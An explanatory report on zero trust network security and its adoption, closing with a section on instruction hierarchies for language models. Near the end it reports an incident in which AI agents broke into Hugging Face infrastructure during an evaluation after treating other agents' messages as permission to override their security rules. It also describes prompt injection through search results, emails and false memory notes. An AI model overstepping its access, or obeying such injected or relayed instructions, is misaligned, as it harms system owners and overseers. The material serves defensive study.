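Most critics of the perimeter wanted to keep it as one layer of defense. Bellovin argued that cryptography had not made firewalls obsolete, because most break-ins exploit faulty code. Of the 13 advisories that CERT published in 1998, nine concerned buffer overflows and two more concerned bugs in cryptographic software. A certificate proves who is connecting to a program, but it doesn't fix bugs in how the program handles the connection. A firewall keeps most strangers from reaching that program. It also protects old software that has no strong authentication and may never get any.

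In Bellovin's comparison, distributed enforcement removes the single point of failure and protects machines away from the office, but it also has drawbacks. An attacker can exhaust a machine's processor with bogus requests to negotiate encryption keys, and administrators have to collect signs of an intrusion from many machines instead of one. Conventional firewalls were also often better at filtering complicated services. For these reasons, Bellovin also described hybrids, in which a conventional firewall protects the main site and remote machines enforce the same policy for themselves.

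How well a perimeter works also depends on the size of the network. *Implementing a Distributed Firewall*, a later paper by Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, including Bellovin, grants that the perimeter model had worked well for small and medium-sized networks. A small office with one internet connection and no partners on its network has few of the problems that AstraZeneca had.

Even under the Jericho Forum's first commandment, boundary firewalls may still provide "basic network protection", as long as individual systems and data can protect themselves. Simmonds compared the corporate border to a sieve that still keeps out the lumps, by which he meant floods of junk traffic and amateur attackers using other people's tools. Without a firewall, a company would have had to deal with both on every machine it owned.

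## The parts of a zero trust architecture

By 2020, many companies were selling "zero trust" products but had no shared terms for the parts of a zero trust system. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide for security architects written mainly with US federal agencies in mind, proposed a neutral vocabulary. It describes zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, on "a network viewed as compromised". Each decision concerns a subject, which is the person, application or device that requests access, and a resource, which is what the subject requests access to, such as a file, a printer or a payroll service.

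### Seven tenets

In plain words, the guide's tenets are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource that needs protection.
2. Secure all communication, whichever network it crosses. A request from inside the office has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with only the privileges that the task requires. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
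4. Decide by a policy that takes changing facts into account, such as the condition of the device, the time of day and the user's past behavior.
5. Monitor the condition of every device, and trust none of them inherently.
6. Authenticate and authorize before giving access, and keep re-evaluating while the access lasts.
7. Collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

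Under the second tenet, a request gets no privilege for coming from inside the network, but the fourth still allows location as evidence, as the Jericho Forum did. For instance, a policy may refuse requests from foreign addresses, but it can't approve a request just because it came from the office.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organization may not reach in full. They also limit the tenets to an organization's own work and its work with partners. The operator of a public website can't impose the tenets on anonymous visitors, because it controls neither their accounts nor their devices.

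### One request from start to finish

Suppose a personnel officer working from home wants to open an employee's record in a company database. A policy enforcement point between the officer and the database passes or blocks the traffic. It often has two pieces, a software agent on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The enforcement point follows instructions from a policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine decides whether to allow access, and the administrator opens or closes the connection accordingly.

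NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a practice guide from 2025, breaks the process into finer steps. Applied to the officer's request, they run roughly as follows:

1. When the database comes online, the system verifies its identity and checks that the machine hosting it complies with company policy. From then on, the gateway is the only way to reach it.
2. The officer asks for a record. The agent on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point, together with the officer's identity and credentials.
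3. The policy engine authenticates the officer, looks up the officer's privileges and gathers whatever else the policy requires, such as whether the laptop has its security updates.
4. The engine grants or refuses the request and logs the decision.
5. If the engine grants it, the administrator gives the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address and a session key. An encrypted session begins, and the record reaches the laptop.
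6. During the session, the enforcement point periodically asks the officer to log in again and the laptop to report its condition. The administrator closes the session when the officer finishes, the time runs out, a check fails or a security alert arrives.

The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" come from XACML, an older standard for access control. *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, a review by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, objects that splitting the decision point into an engine and an administrator adds no value and can cause confusion. Some products combine the two.

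The instructions that set up the connection travel on one channel, the control plane, and the records sent over it travel on another, the data plane. Laptops and databases can't directly access the control plane, so text inside a record can't reconfigure the gateway. A language model has no comparable separation between instructions and data.

The sixth step is less thorough in practice than the tenets suggest. Ideally, the enforcement point would wait for a decision on every action within a session, but NIST concedes that this may cost too much. In most cases, the enforcement point instead holds rules about which actions to allow and when to demand another check. The companion guide *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) describes a similar compromise for applications made up of many small services that call one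 another. The services authenticate each other when they open a connection but not for each call, which would slow the application too much. To limit the risk, the guide calls for short connections, in some configurations only 15 to 30 minutes. An intruder who captures a service just after it has authenticated may be able to use the open connection for that long.

Encryption and inspection conflicted in Kindervag's rules. NIST describes reconciling them by placing the enforcement point next to the subject, where it can inspect requests before encryption, or next to the resource, where it can decrypt them. Another system, possibly the resource itself, can also do the monitoring and report the results.

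### One record allowed, another refused

Suppose the officer is responsible for the sales department. The table shows how a policy might treat five requests from this one person.

| Request | Fact that matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open a salesperson's record | The officer handles sales staff | Allowed |
| Open an engineer's record a minute later | The officer has no privileges over engineering staff | Refused |
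| Change the salesperson's address from a laptop that lacks a security update | The policy requires an up-to-date laptop for changes | Reading allowed, changes refused |
| Change the salesperson's bank account | The policy requires an extra login check for this action | Allowed after the check |
| Open a hundred more records that afternoon | The officer usually opens 20 to 30 a day | Alert, and possibly another login check |

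In the first two rows, the person, laptop, network and credentials are the same, and only the record differs. A perimeter firewall would have let the officer's machine reach the database both times. Only the database's own rules, if it had any, could then have refused the second request.

Some component has to check which record the officer wants to tell the two requests apart. A network rule that allows connections only from certain addresses on a certain port can only grant or deny the officer access to the whole database. Chandramouli and Butcher contrast these rules with identity-based ones, which can let one named application read another's public pages and do nothing else. They also want the system to verify, for each request to a service, that the authenticated user is allowed to act on the resources named in the request.

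The table also illustrates least privilege, the principle that a subject should have only the access its task requires. Rose and colleagues add that an organization should assign privileges to people individually, not simply because they fit a role, so a personnel officer would not automatically be able to open every personnel record. Privileges can also be temporary. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario tested in NIST's laboratory in which an organization grants access for one part of a business process and revokes it when the process is complete.

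### How the policy engine decides

Rose and colleagues call the engine's decision procedure the trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, a database of subjects and their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the requirements for the resource, and reports of current threats.

A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition set for the resource. A score-based algorithm combines the evidence into a confidence level and grants access if that level exceeds the resource's threshold. In its simplest form, the confidence level is a weighted sum, S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the value of one piece of evidence and wᵢ is its weight.

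Suppose a valid login has a weight of 0.4, a company laptop in good condition 0.3, normal behavior 0.2 and a plausible location 0.1, and each counts as either 1 or 0. Ordinary records require more than 0.6 and salary records more than 0.8. An officer whose laptop lacks an update scores 0.7, enough only for ordinary records. A thief who has the officer's login, imitates the officer's habits and connects from a plausible location, but uses an unknown laptop, also scores 0.7, because good evidence on some factors makes up for a failure on another. A criteria-based algorithm that requires a company laptop would stop the thief, but if it also requires the update, it would lock out the officer.

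Algorithms also differ in whether they use a subject's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, so it can be faster, but it can miss an attack that stays within the subject's role. For example, the officer might be allowed to open each of the hundred extra records in the table. A contextual algorithm compares the request with recent behavior and would detect the jump in volume. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms, though they warn that constant login prompts for normal work make a system hard to use. A thief could also evade a limit on volume by copying 25 records a day, which would look much like the officer's own activity.

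Whichever algorithm an organization chooses, its first policies will probably contain errors. Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning phase and suggest running a new system mostly in a mode that reports violations without blocking them. Administrators can use that time to learn what normal use looks like. Some flagged requests will be legitimate work that nobody had written down.

### Planning for an intruder inside

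In security engineering, "assume breach" means designing a system as if an attacker had already got in. Rose and colleagues say that devices on a private network should always act as though an attacker is present there, by authenticating every connection and encrypting all traffic. Chandramouli and Butcher likewise tell designers to write policies on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the corporate network. Security controls must therefore limit what an attacker can reach from any one machine, as well as keep attackers out.

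One method is microsegmentation, which places each resource, or a small group of related ones, in its own section of the network behind its own gateway. An attacker who compromises a machine in one section has to pass another enforcement point to reach another section, which restricts lateral movement.

Microsegmentation shrinks the area of unchecked trust without removing it. Rose and colleagues use the term "implicit trust zone" for the area behind an enforcement point, where everything is trusted to the level set by the last check. They compare it to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix with crew and staff near the gates, and everyone there counts as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have passed it, so the zone behind it should be as small as possible.

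Old software often prevents an organization from keeping zones small. A legacy database may be unable to communicate with its own gateway, so the organization puts one gateway in front of a whole data center. That gateway can't protect each resource separately, and subjects who pass it may see resources they have no permission to use. The machines behind it are in much the same position as machines behind the older perimeter, on a smaller scale.

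Segments defined by network addresses also need constant maintenance in cloud systems, where programs frequently move between machines. Rules based on a service's identity remain valid when it moves. Chandramouli and Butcher still keep both kinds of rules, because existing regulations require network rules and a service's location can help in judging risk.

### What an organization still has to trust

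Zero trust architecture moves trust away from the network and concentrates it in fewer components. The first is the enforcement point, since a check is useless if traffic can go around it. Chandramouli and Butcher require that enforcement be impossible to bypass, verifiable, and independent of the application's code, so that a bug in the application doesn't disable the check.

The decision point is even more sensitive. Subversion of the decision process is the first threat that Rose and colleagues list. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can disrupt the organization's work by mistake or approve access that nobody should have. An attacker who captures the policy administrator can open connections that the engine would have refused. Rose and colleagues recommend configuring and monitoring these components carefully, and logging and auditing every change. These measures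 make improper changes easier to discover but may not prevent them.

The decision point relies on the identity provider, which manages accounts and confirms who is logging in. In Chandramouli and Butcher's design, the identity provider issues a signed token that represents the user, and each service that receives the token verifies the signature. If the identity provider issues a token to the wrong person, the signature is still valid, so every service accepts the token.

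Stolen credentials cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. As in BeyondCorp, an intruder with an employee's credentials and company laptop can still use whatever that employee is allowed to use. Rose and colleagues therefore expect attackers to concentrate on accounts with valuable access, including those that can make payments. They write that the design prevents compromised accounts from being used to move laterally through the network, but this is true only to the extent that the policies are narrow and the gateways enforce them correctly.

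The engine's decisions also depend on how complete its information is. NIST and 24 technology companies built 19 example systems for the 2025 guide, and Borchert and colleagues report gaps in several. Two of the earliest systems verified the user and the user's device but not the machine hosting the resource. Larger systems often had several decision points that didn't share information. One might have data showing that a laptop violated company policy while another had data showing that its user was behaving suspiciously, and neither could combine the two facts. Each decision point also kept its own policies, which made the full set of rules hard to understand.

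Rose and colleagues also discuss software agents that administer the system, sometimes in place of a human. They regard it as an open question how such agents should prove their identity to the policy engine. An agent may need only a simple key where a person would need several login factors, so an attacker could steal the key and impersonate the agent. An attacker who can interact with the agent might also trick it into granting access or performing a task for the attacker. They described this attack, an example of the confused deputy problem, two years before the term "prompt injection" existed.

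The other threats on the list concern availability and information. If an attack or a cloud provider's error makes the decision point unreachable, employees may be unable to work at all. Encryption hides some traffic from the organization's monitoring, which may then have to rely on details such as addresses and times. An intruder can use stored logs and policies to learn which accounts are worth stealing. Proprietary data formats can also tie an organization to a supplier that has suffered a security failure.

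### Authorized access to false data

These decisions determine whether a subject may use a resource, not whether the data in it is true or harmless. If a clerk who is authorized to edit a salesperson's record enters the wrong bank account number, the officer's next request will still pass every check, and the gateway will deliver the wrong number over an encrypted channel. NIST includes data integrity among the supporting functions but defines it as protection from unauthorized modification, which doesn't cover a mistake by an authorized clerk.

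Some supporting tools do examine content. NIST's list includes scanners for malicious code and protection against phishing, and Chandramouli and Butcher want applications to validate their inputs against attacks such as SQL injection. Their guide otherwise excludes rules about the content of an application's messages. These tools and checks can detect malicious code or malformed input, but they can't determine whether a supplier has changed banks.

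In the invoice case, the company's mail system could follow all seven tenets. The employee has permission to read the email, the laptop is in good condition and the connection is encrypted, but the account number in the email may still belong to a thief. An extra login check before the payment would confirm that the employee approved it, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

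## What zero trust adoption achieved and left uncovered

Most organizations now have a zero trust strategy, but far fewer have carried one out across their systems. There is little evidence of how much adoption has reduced the harm from attacks. The record is mainly surveys, analysts' forecasts and US government audits, which cover plans and completed tasks far more often than failed attacks.

### What counts as adoption

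Gartner, a research firm that sells advice on zero trust projects, surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023. Its *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) reports that 63 percent of organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. For most organizations, the strategy covered half or less of their environment and mitigated a quarter or less of their overall risk.

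The two figures would be consistent if, for example, half of a company's risk lay in the half of its systems that the strategy covers, and the new controls removed half of that risk (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). But the risk figure is an estimate, not a count of prevented attacks. The 63 percent also includes both a company that has protected a tenth of its systems and one that has protected them all.

Other definitions give very different results. In January 2023, Gartner (2023) put the share of large enterprises with a "mature and measurable" program at less than 1 percent. VentureBeat, covering the same research that week, wrote that 97 percent of companies had a zero trust initiative or planned to start one within 18 months. Both can be true, because starting a program is much easier than bringing it to maturity.

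Gartner predicted that the 1 percent would grow to 10 percent by 2026. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count using the same definition, so it's hard to say whether the forecast came true. The closest thing to a common scale is the maturity model from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It has four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal), which apply separately to identity, devices, networks, applications and data. A company may therefore be Advanced at checking logins but still Traditional at handling data.

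Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner with long experience in federal agencies, describes most organizations as still somewhere between Traditional and Initial. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with Gartner's expectation that 90 percent of large enterprises would not be mature by now.

### The mandate for civilian agencies

Zero trust adoption is better documented in the US government than in private companies, because the government set deadlines and then audited its agencies. In January 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09, which told civilian agencies to meet specific zero trust goals by the end of fiscal year 2024. According to OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the aim was "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", so an agency could meet the deadline and still have years of work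 ahead.

Help Net Security's *Where do federal agencies stand with zero trust implementation?* describes a contractor-commissioned survey of 300 federal officials from 2022. Of those officials, 63 percent expected their agencies to meet the requirements on time or early, although only 52 percent said their agencies were actively implementing a strategy. But six months before the deadline, Gartner (2024) predicted that 75 percent of federal agencies would fail to implement zero trust policies through 2026 because they lacked money and expertise.

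The best evidence on that forecast is a November 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) compared the zero trust plans of 22 major civilian agencies with selected federal guidance. As of August 2026, five agencies had fully addressed it and 17 had not. Officials cited limited staffing and funding among the reasons.

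GAO's finding on 17 of 22 agencies, or 77 percent, is close to Gartner's forecast but doesn't confirm it, because GAO assessed planning documents and Gartner forecast implementation. An agency may have good gateways in front of its databases despite an incomplete plan, or may have completed its plan and built very little. The headline *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) blurs this distinction by describing GAO's result as adoption. GAO notes that agencies continue to implement zero trust on their systems despite the gaps in their plans.

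Bracken reports that 13 agencies had documented the maturity of all their most valuable and highest-impact systems, six had done so partly and three not at all. GAO also told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish identifying the actors in their IT environments. Until they do, a policy engine can't make sensible decisions about the users and programs they haven't listed.

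Outsiders may never learn much more than this. Gartner warned in 2024 that agencies might stay vague about their progress to avoid revealing their weaknesses to attackers. MeriTalk, a trade publication, likewise said that the progress updates due from about 100 agencies that year might not be public.

### The Defense Department's 2027 deadline

FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026) counts 152 tasks in the Defense Department's zero trust plan, 91 for the "target level" and 61 more for the "advanced level". The department's 2022 strategy requires every component, such as the Army or the Defense Health Agency, to reach the target level by September 30, 2027, the end of the fiscal year. In 2024, officials had instructions to move significantly faster, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024).

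The Defense Department was far behind in February 2025. U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* reports the official figure that month: the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities. The strategy was 28 months old, and the deadline was 31 months away. Finishing on time would require an average of 2.8 percentage points a month, more than five times the pace until then. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of the early work was planning and the tasks differ in size, but it shows how much the department still had to do.

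Col. Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the department's zero trust office, blamed two missing capabilities: tools for managing identities and access, and software that automatically tags data by sensitivity (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance*, 2025). Kipe expected to have both by the end of September 2025. In November 2026, however, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system (Mitchell, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, 2026). Individual components may have had their own identity tools, but DISA called the department-wide system the "critical first layer" of the architecture, and the deadline was less than 11 months away.

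The department's own reviewers disagreed about the quality of its plans. GovCIO Media reports that the zero trust office evaluated 39 component plans and approved every one. The department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) later found that only seven of the 11 components it checked had a plan with every element Congress required. The Defense Media Activity could not fill in its schedule because it did not know what equipment it had. The National Guard Bureau left out details because it assumed that the Army's and Air Force's plans covered its systems. The Defense Legal Services Agency had not submitted a plan. In June 2025, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of 24 Defense business programs had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

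The inspector general's audit also shows that buying technology solves only part of the problem. Thunderdome, a package DISA was developing for other components, covered 85 of the 91 target-level activities by January 2025. A month later, the department reported completing 14 percent of them. Each component still had to connect its own users, devices and applications.

In 2026 the National Security Agency published guidelines that sort the target-level work into a discovery phase and two implementation phases. According to ITPro's *What security teams need to know*, the guidelines set out what each activity requires and which activities come before and after it. The ordering is useful because a component can't write rules for applications it hasn't found yet. But the guidelines came out more than three years into a five-year program.

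### Why the work stalls

Officials and practitioners mention old systems more than any other obstacle. In the 2022 survey of federal officials, 58 percent named rebuilding or replacing them as a main challenge. Resilient Cyber describes software that can't work with modern identity systems. It also describes "flat" networks, which weren't designed for microsegmentation and in which any machine can contact almost any other.

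Mergers add to the difficulty. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a large company with 200 business units and a mix of identity providers left over from a decade of acquisitions. If each unit had 10 job roles and 50 applications, the company would have to decide access for 100,000 combinations of role and application. If 1 percent of those decisions needed to change each month, the company would have to make 1,000 corrections. Rules for broad groups would reduce the work but give many people access they don't need, contrary to least privilege.

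Running the finished system takes skill too. DISA's director, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, told an audience in November 2026 that operating a zero trust environment is "non-trivial" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). Staff have to configure firewalls, enforcement points and network segments that depend on one another. Stanton called it "a dream" to expect a military command to do this without dedicated training. He wants to automate configuration changes, but warned that the department's systems are too complex to do so safely unless it standardizes them first.

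When a policy mistakenly blocks legitimate work, an administrator may grant a waiver that nobody later removes, or employees may find a way around the system. Gartner's Jeremy D'Hoinne listed such employee "bypasses" among the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. For example, a salesperson who can't open a contract while traveling might keep a copy in a personal account. The company's gateway would then record fewer risky requests, even though the contract had become easier to steal.

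### Products sold as zero trust

Buyers have trouble telling whether a product sold as zero trust provides it. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2022) observed that there was no widely accepted definition of what a fully functional zero trust architecture looks like in practice. Gartner defines zero trust as a set of design principles, not a specific product. Many products sold as zero trust handle only remote access. A company that replaces its VPN with one of them can control more precisely what employees reach from home, but if its office network stays flat, an intruder there can move around as before.

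The products themselves can also be insecure. At the DEF CON 33 hacking conference in August 2025, David Cash and Rich Warren of the security firm AmberWolf presented flaws in access products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. Zscaler's service did not properly verify the signature on the identity provider's statement confirming who a user is, so an attacker could get in without a genuine login.

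NIST had warned that attackers would target the decision process. When thousands of companies rely on the same cloud vendor to verify logins, one bug in that process can expose all of them. Zero trust's own rules call for verifying the kind of statement that Zscaler's service accepted without verification, so the flaws don't refute the design. They do show that a company can buy a product sold as zero trust and still have defenses that depend on an unverified claim.

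### Attacks outside its reach

Gartner also predicted in 2023 that, through 2026, more than half of cyberattacks would target areas that zero trust controls don't cover and can't mitigate. Besides employee bypasses, D'Hoinne's examples were social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people) and attacks on public APIs. An API is an interface through which programs send requests to one another, such as the one a phone app uses to fetch a customer's account. Ted Miracco, whose company sells protection for APIs, told VentureBeat that many attacks on APIs come through authenticated connections. For example, an attacker with a valid account may be able to get other customers' data if the application doesn't check whose data each account may see.

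Testing this forecast would require sorting attacks by whether zero trust covers them, and many fit both categories. When an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, zero trust has not prevented the deception, but narrow access policies can limit the damage. Analysts could classify the same attack as outside the scope of zero trust or as a success for least privilege.

Zero trust does not yet cover some equipment, for technical reasons. The inspector general's audit found that, as of November 2024, the Defense Department had no finished zero trust policies for weapons or for operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment such as the ventilation that keeps operating rooms sterile in military hospitals. In a weapon, constantly verifying each process could delay a launch and cause a mission to fail. By December 2025 the department had published guidance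 for operational technology, but *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) gives only a notional date of fiscal 2030 for operational technology to reach the target level. For ordinary IT, the date for the advanced level is fiscal 2032.

### Evidence of benefit

The evidence that zero trust reduces harm consists mostly of estimates and anecdotes. Kipe said the 14 percent of completed work was in areas where the Defense Department "could stop adversarial lateral movement". If so, the department started in the right place, but this is an official's description of what the controls can do rather than a result from an attack or a test. Gartner's finding that 65 percent of organizations implementing a strategy reported no failures is about how the projects went and doesn't show how secure the networks were afterward.

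The most concrete success story comes from Mariappan, an executive at the vendor Zscaler, who recounts that in early 2024 the government told civilian agencies to disconnect Ivanti's remote access products, which had serious security flaws. By Mariappan's account, agencies quickly switched to a zero trust product and resumed work with little downtime. Fast replacement is a benefit, especially when attackers are already exploiting the old product. But Zscaler sells the alternative, and Mariappan doesn't compare these agencies with any that switched to another kind of product.

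Better evidence is hard to get, partly because organizations that adopt zero trust early probably differ from the rest. They may have larger budgets and more skilled staff, which would reduce their losses even without zero trust. An organization that starts logging every request will also discover intrusions it would once have missed, so its incident count may rise even as its security improves.

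A direct test would avoid some of these problems. Testers could start from one captured laptop before the change and again after it, and count how many machines and records they reach within a week. If they reached 400 machines the first time and 20 the second, the drop would show how much the change had limited lateral movement. A large organization could also introduce the controls in randomly chosen divisions first and use the others for comparison. Congress required the Defense Department's zero trust principles to support "metrics-based assessment plans". The inspector general explains that these plans should provide the data to judge whether the strategy delivers its expected benefits.

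Breaches are equally hard to interpret without such data. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported an intrusion that could put a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. Experts cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) took it as a sign that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state. The breach counts against zero trust only if the relevant controls were in place and the intruders got past them. If the controls were missing, the breach is evidence of slow adoption. If the controls confined the intruders to one part of the platform, they may have prevented a larger loss.

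## Instruction hierarchies and the authority of roles

Zero trust architecture stopped granting privileges based on network location. Developers of language models have mostly kept granting them based on the role slot a text occupies, and have tried to make this reliable by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that OpenAI calls its chain of command. The hierarchy therefore refines positional trust rather than replacing it.

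### Aligned and misaligned instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Instructions in a stranger's web page could control such a model as effectively as instructions from its developer. The paper proposed ranking the system message first, the user's message second, the model's own earlier output third and tool results last.

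Most lower-ranked instructions are legitimate, so a model can't ignore everything below the top rank. Wallace and colleagues therefore call an instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones and misaligned if it doesn't. When a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned. An order to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned. A request to explain the equations of fluid flow is also misaligned because it has nothing to do with selling cars, even though it breaks no rule. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on without it, and otherwise refuse.

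For aligned instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread them over different roles. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To produce attacks on web browsing, they trained a second model to write instructions into search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first.

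A stricter rule for tasks such as translation treated every instruction in the user's text as misaligned. In one test, the user's text included an instruction to output only a function call. The comparison model obeyed it, while the trained model translated it into Spanish.

The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, was up to 63 percent more robust on the main tests. It also improved by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack that were not in its training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Training worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

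They also treated every instruction found through browsing or tool use as misaligned in their training data. This simplification matters for agents because it excludes authority delegated to a repository's AGENTS file or a permission checker.

### OpenAI's current levels

The Model Spec has changed several times since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The chain's five levels date from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. They apply to the Spec's own policies as well as to messages, so they don't match the role labels one for one.

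| Level | Where its rules come from | Who can set them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, but no developer or user |
| Developer | The developer, or a default in the Spec | The developer |
| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | The user, by asking |
| Guideline | The Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |

For example, OpenAI gives its policy against abuse less authority than a user's request, so the model should generally mock a user who asks it to. A user's request does not override the hard safety boundary against helping with a bomb.

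Tool results don't appear in the table. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first version ranked tools just below users, and his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records a later order with "untrusted text" at the bottom. Leaving such text out of the ranking is clearer, because putting a tool last suggests that the model should follow its instructions whenever nobody ranked higher objects. Under the Spec, a tool has no authority unless someone delegates authority to it.

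OpenAI has since adjusted how delegation works. An October 2025 update let models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The 2026 version adds that a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. It also lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk. However, it moves the principle of controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes little difference, given what users could already do.

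The new version of the Model Spec relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to go beyond specific instructions and understand the intentions behind them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want. This helps in cases like the wiki page with added security steps, where following the request literally would do harm. But it also gives outsiders another way to influence the model, because a false note about the user's preferences in the model's memory can affect how it interprets the user's next instruction, even if the note contains no instructions.

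Models' behavior can lag behind the Spec. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the update.

### Anthropic's looser ranking

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also ranks Anthropic, operators and users, but states that the order is not strict. Users keep some protections that operators can't remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some of the trust the role would otherwise bring. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and thinks the new Spec has widened the difference.

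Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its model to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. The constitution also tells Claude to trust a channel only as much as its security warrants, which depends on who could write to or corrupt the channel and whether Claude can inspect it. Claude should never assume that a channel is fully secure. This guidance comes close to the condition under which a slot identifies an author, but usually only the harness or its operator can check whether that condition holds.

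The constitution applies similar caution to approvals that one AI agent relays to another. If the messenger had no authority to approve the action, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation, looking for information that would help with their tasks. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

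### The ranking as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy precisely enough to train on. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the order system, developer, user, tool, the permitted set becomes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

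Suppose a system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The system message limits the model to responses that omit the PIN, and the user's request limits it further to those in French. None of these responses satisfies the web page's instruction, so the model ignores that instruction.

The formula works less well when one message mixes good and bad requests. If the user asks for French and for the PIN, no permitted response satisfies both, and a model that applied the formula to the whole message would ignore the request for French too. The model has to test each instruction separately, as OpenAI expects for the shop customer who wants both a thank-you and a discount.

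A bigger problem is that the formula requires the assistant to follow any tool instruction that is compatible with the ones above it. If an email asks the assistant to copy in another address and nobody has forbidden that, the assistant must do it, whereas under the Model Spec the request would have no authority. And when the invoice email only states a new account number, it gives no instruction, so its Cᵢ contains every response and the permitted set still includes paying the thief.

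### Training on conflicts that code can grade

A model may break a high-ranked rule because it obeyed the wrong role or because the task was too hard for it, and training should correct only the first. Guo and colleagues therefore use easy tasks, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON, and make only the conflict difficult. The training runs as follows:

1. A language model drafts a task with a high-ranked instruction, a blank for a lower-ranked message and a short Python program that grades responses. It also writes sample responses that should pass or fail.
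2. The researchers run each grader on its samples, discard those that misjudge them and review the rest by hand.
3. During training, an attacker model without safety restrictions fills in the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, sees whether the response passed, and revises the message within a fixed budget of attempts.
4. The model being trained answers the finished prompt several times. The Python program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that passed more likely.
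5. The attacker then faces the updated model, so its messages get harder to resist even though the attacker itself doesn't change.

If another language model is the judge, the trained model may learn to get high grades from the judge without following the hierarchy. Grading by code avoids this problem. The attacker can write only in the lower-ranked slot, and the grader checks only the higher-ranked instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever the attacker writes. However, this method works only for a narrow range of tasks that a program can check, such as avoiding a banned word. It can't grade whether a model correctly judged that an account belongs to a supplier, because a program can't determine that from the text alone.

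GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, so its failures fell by almost two thirds. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. No program could have graded those safety conversations, so the model had applied what it learned from simple tasks to more complicated ones.

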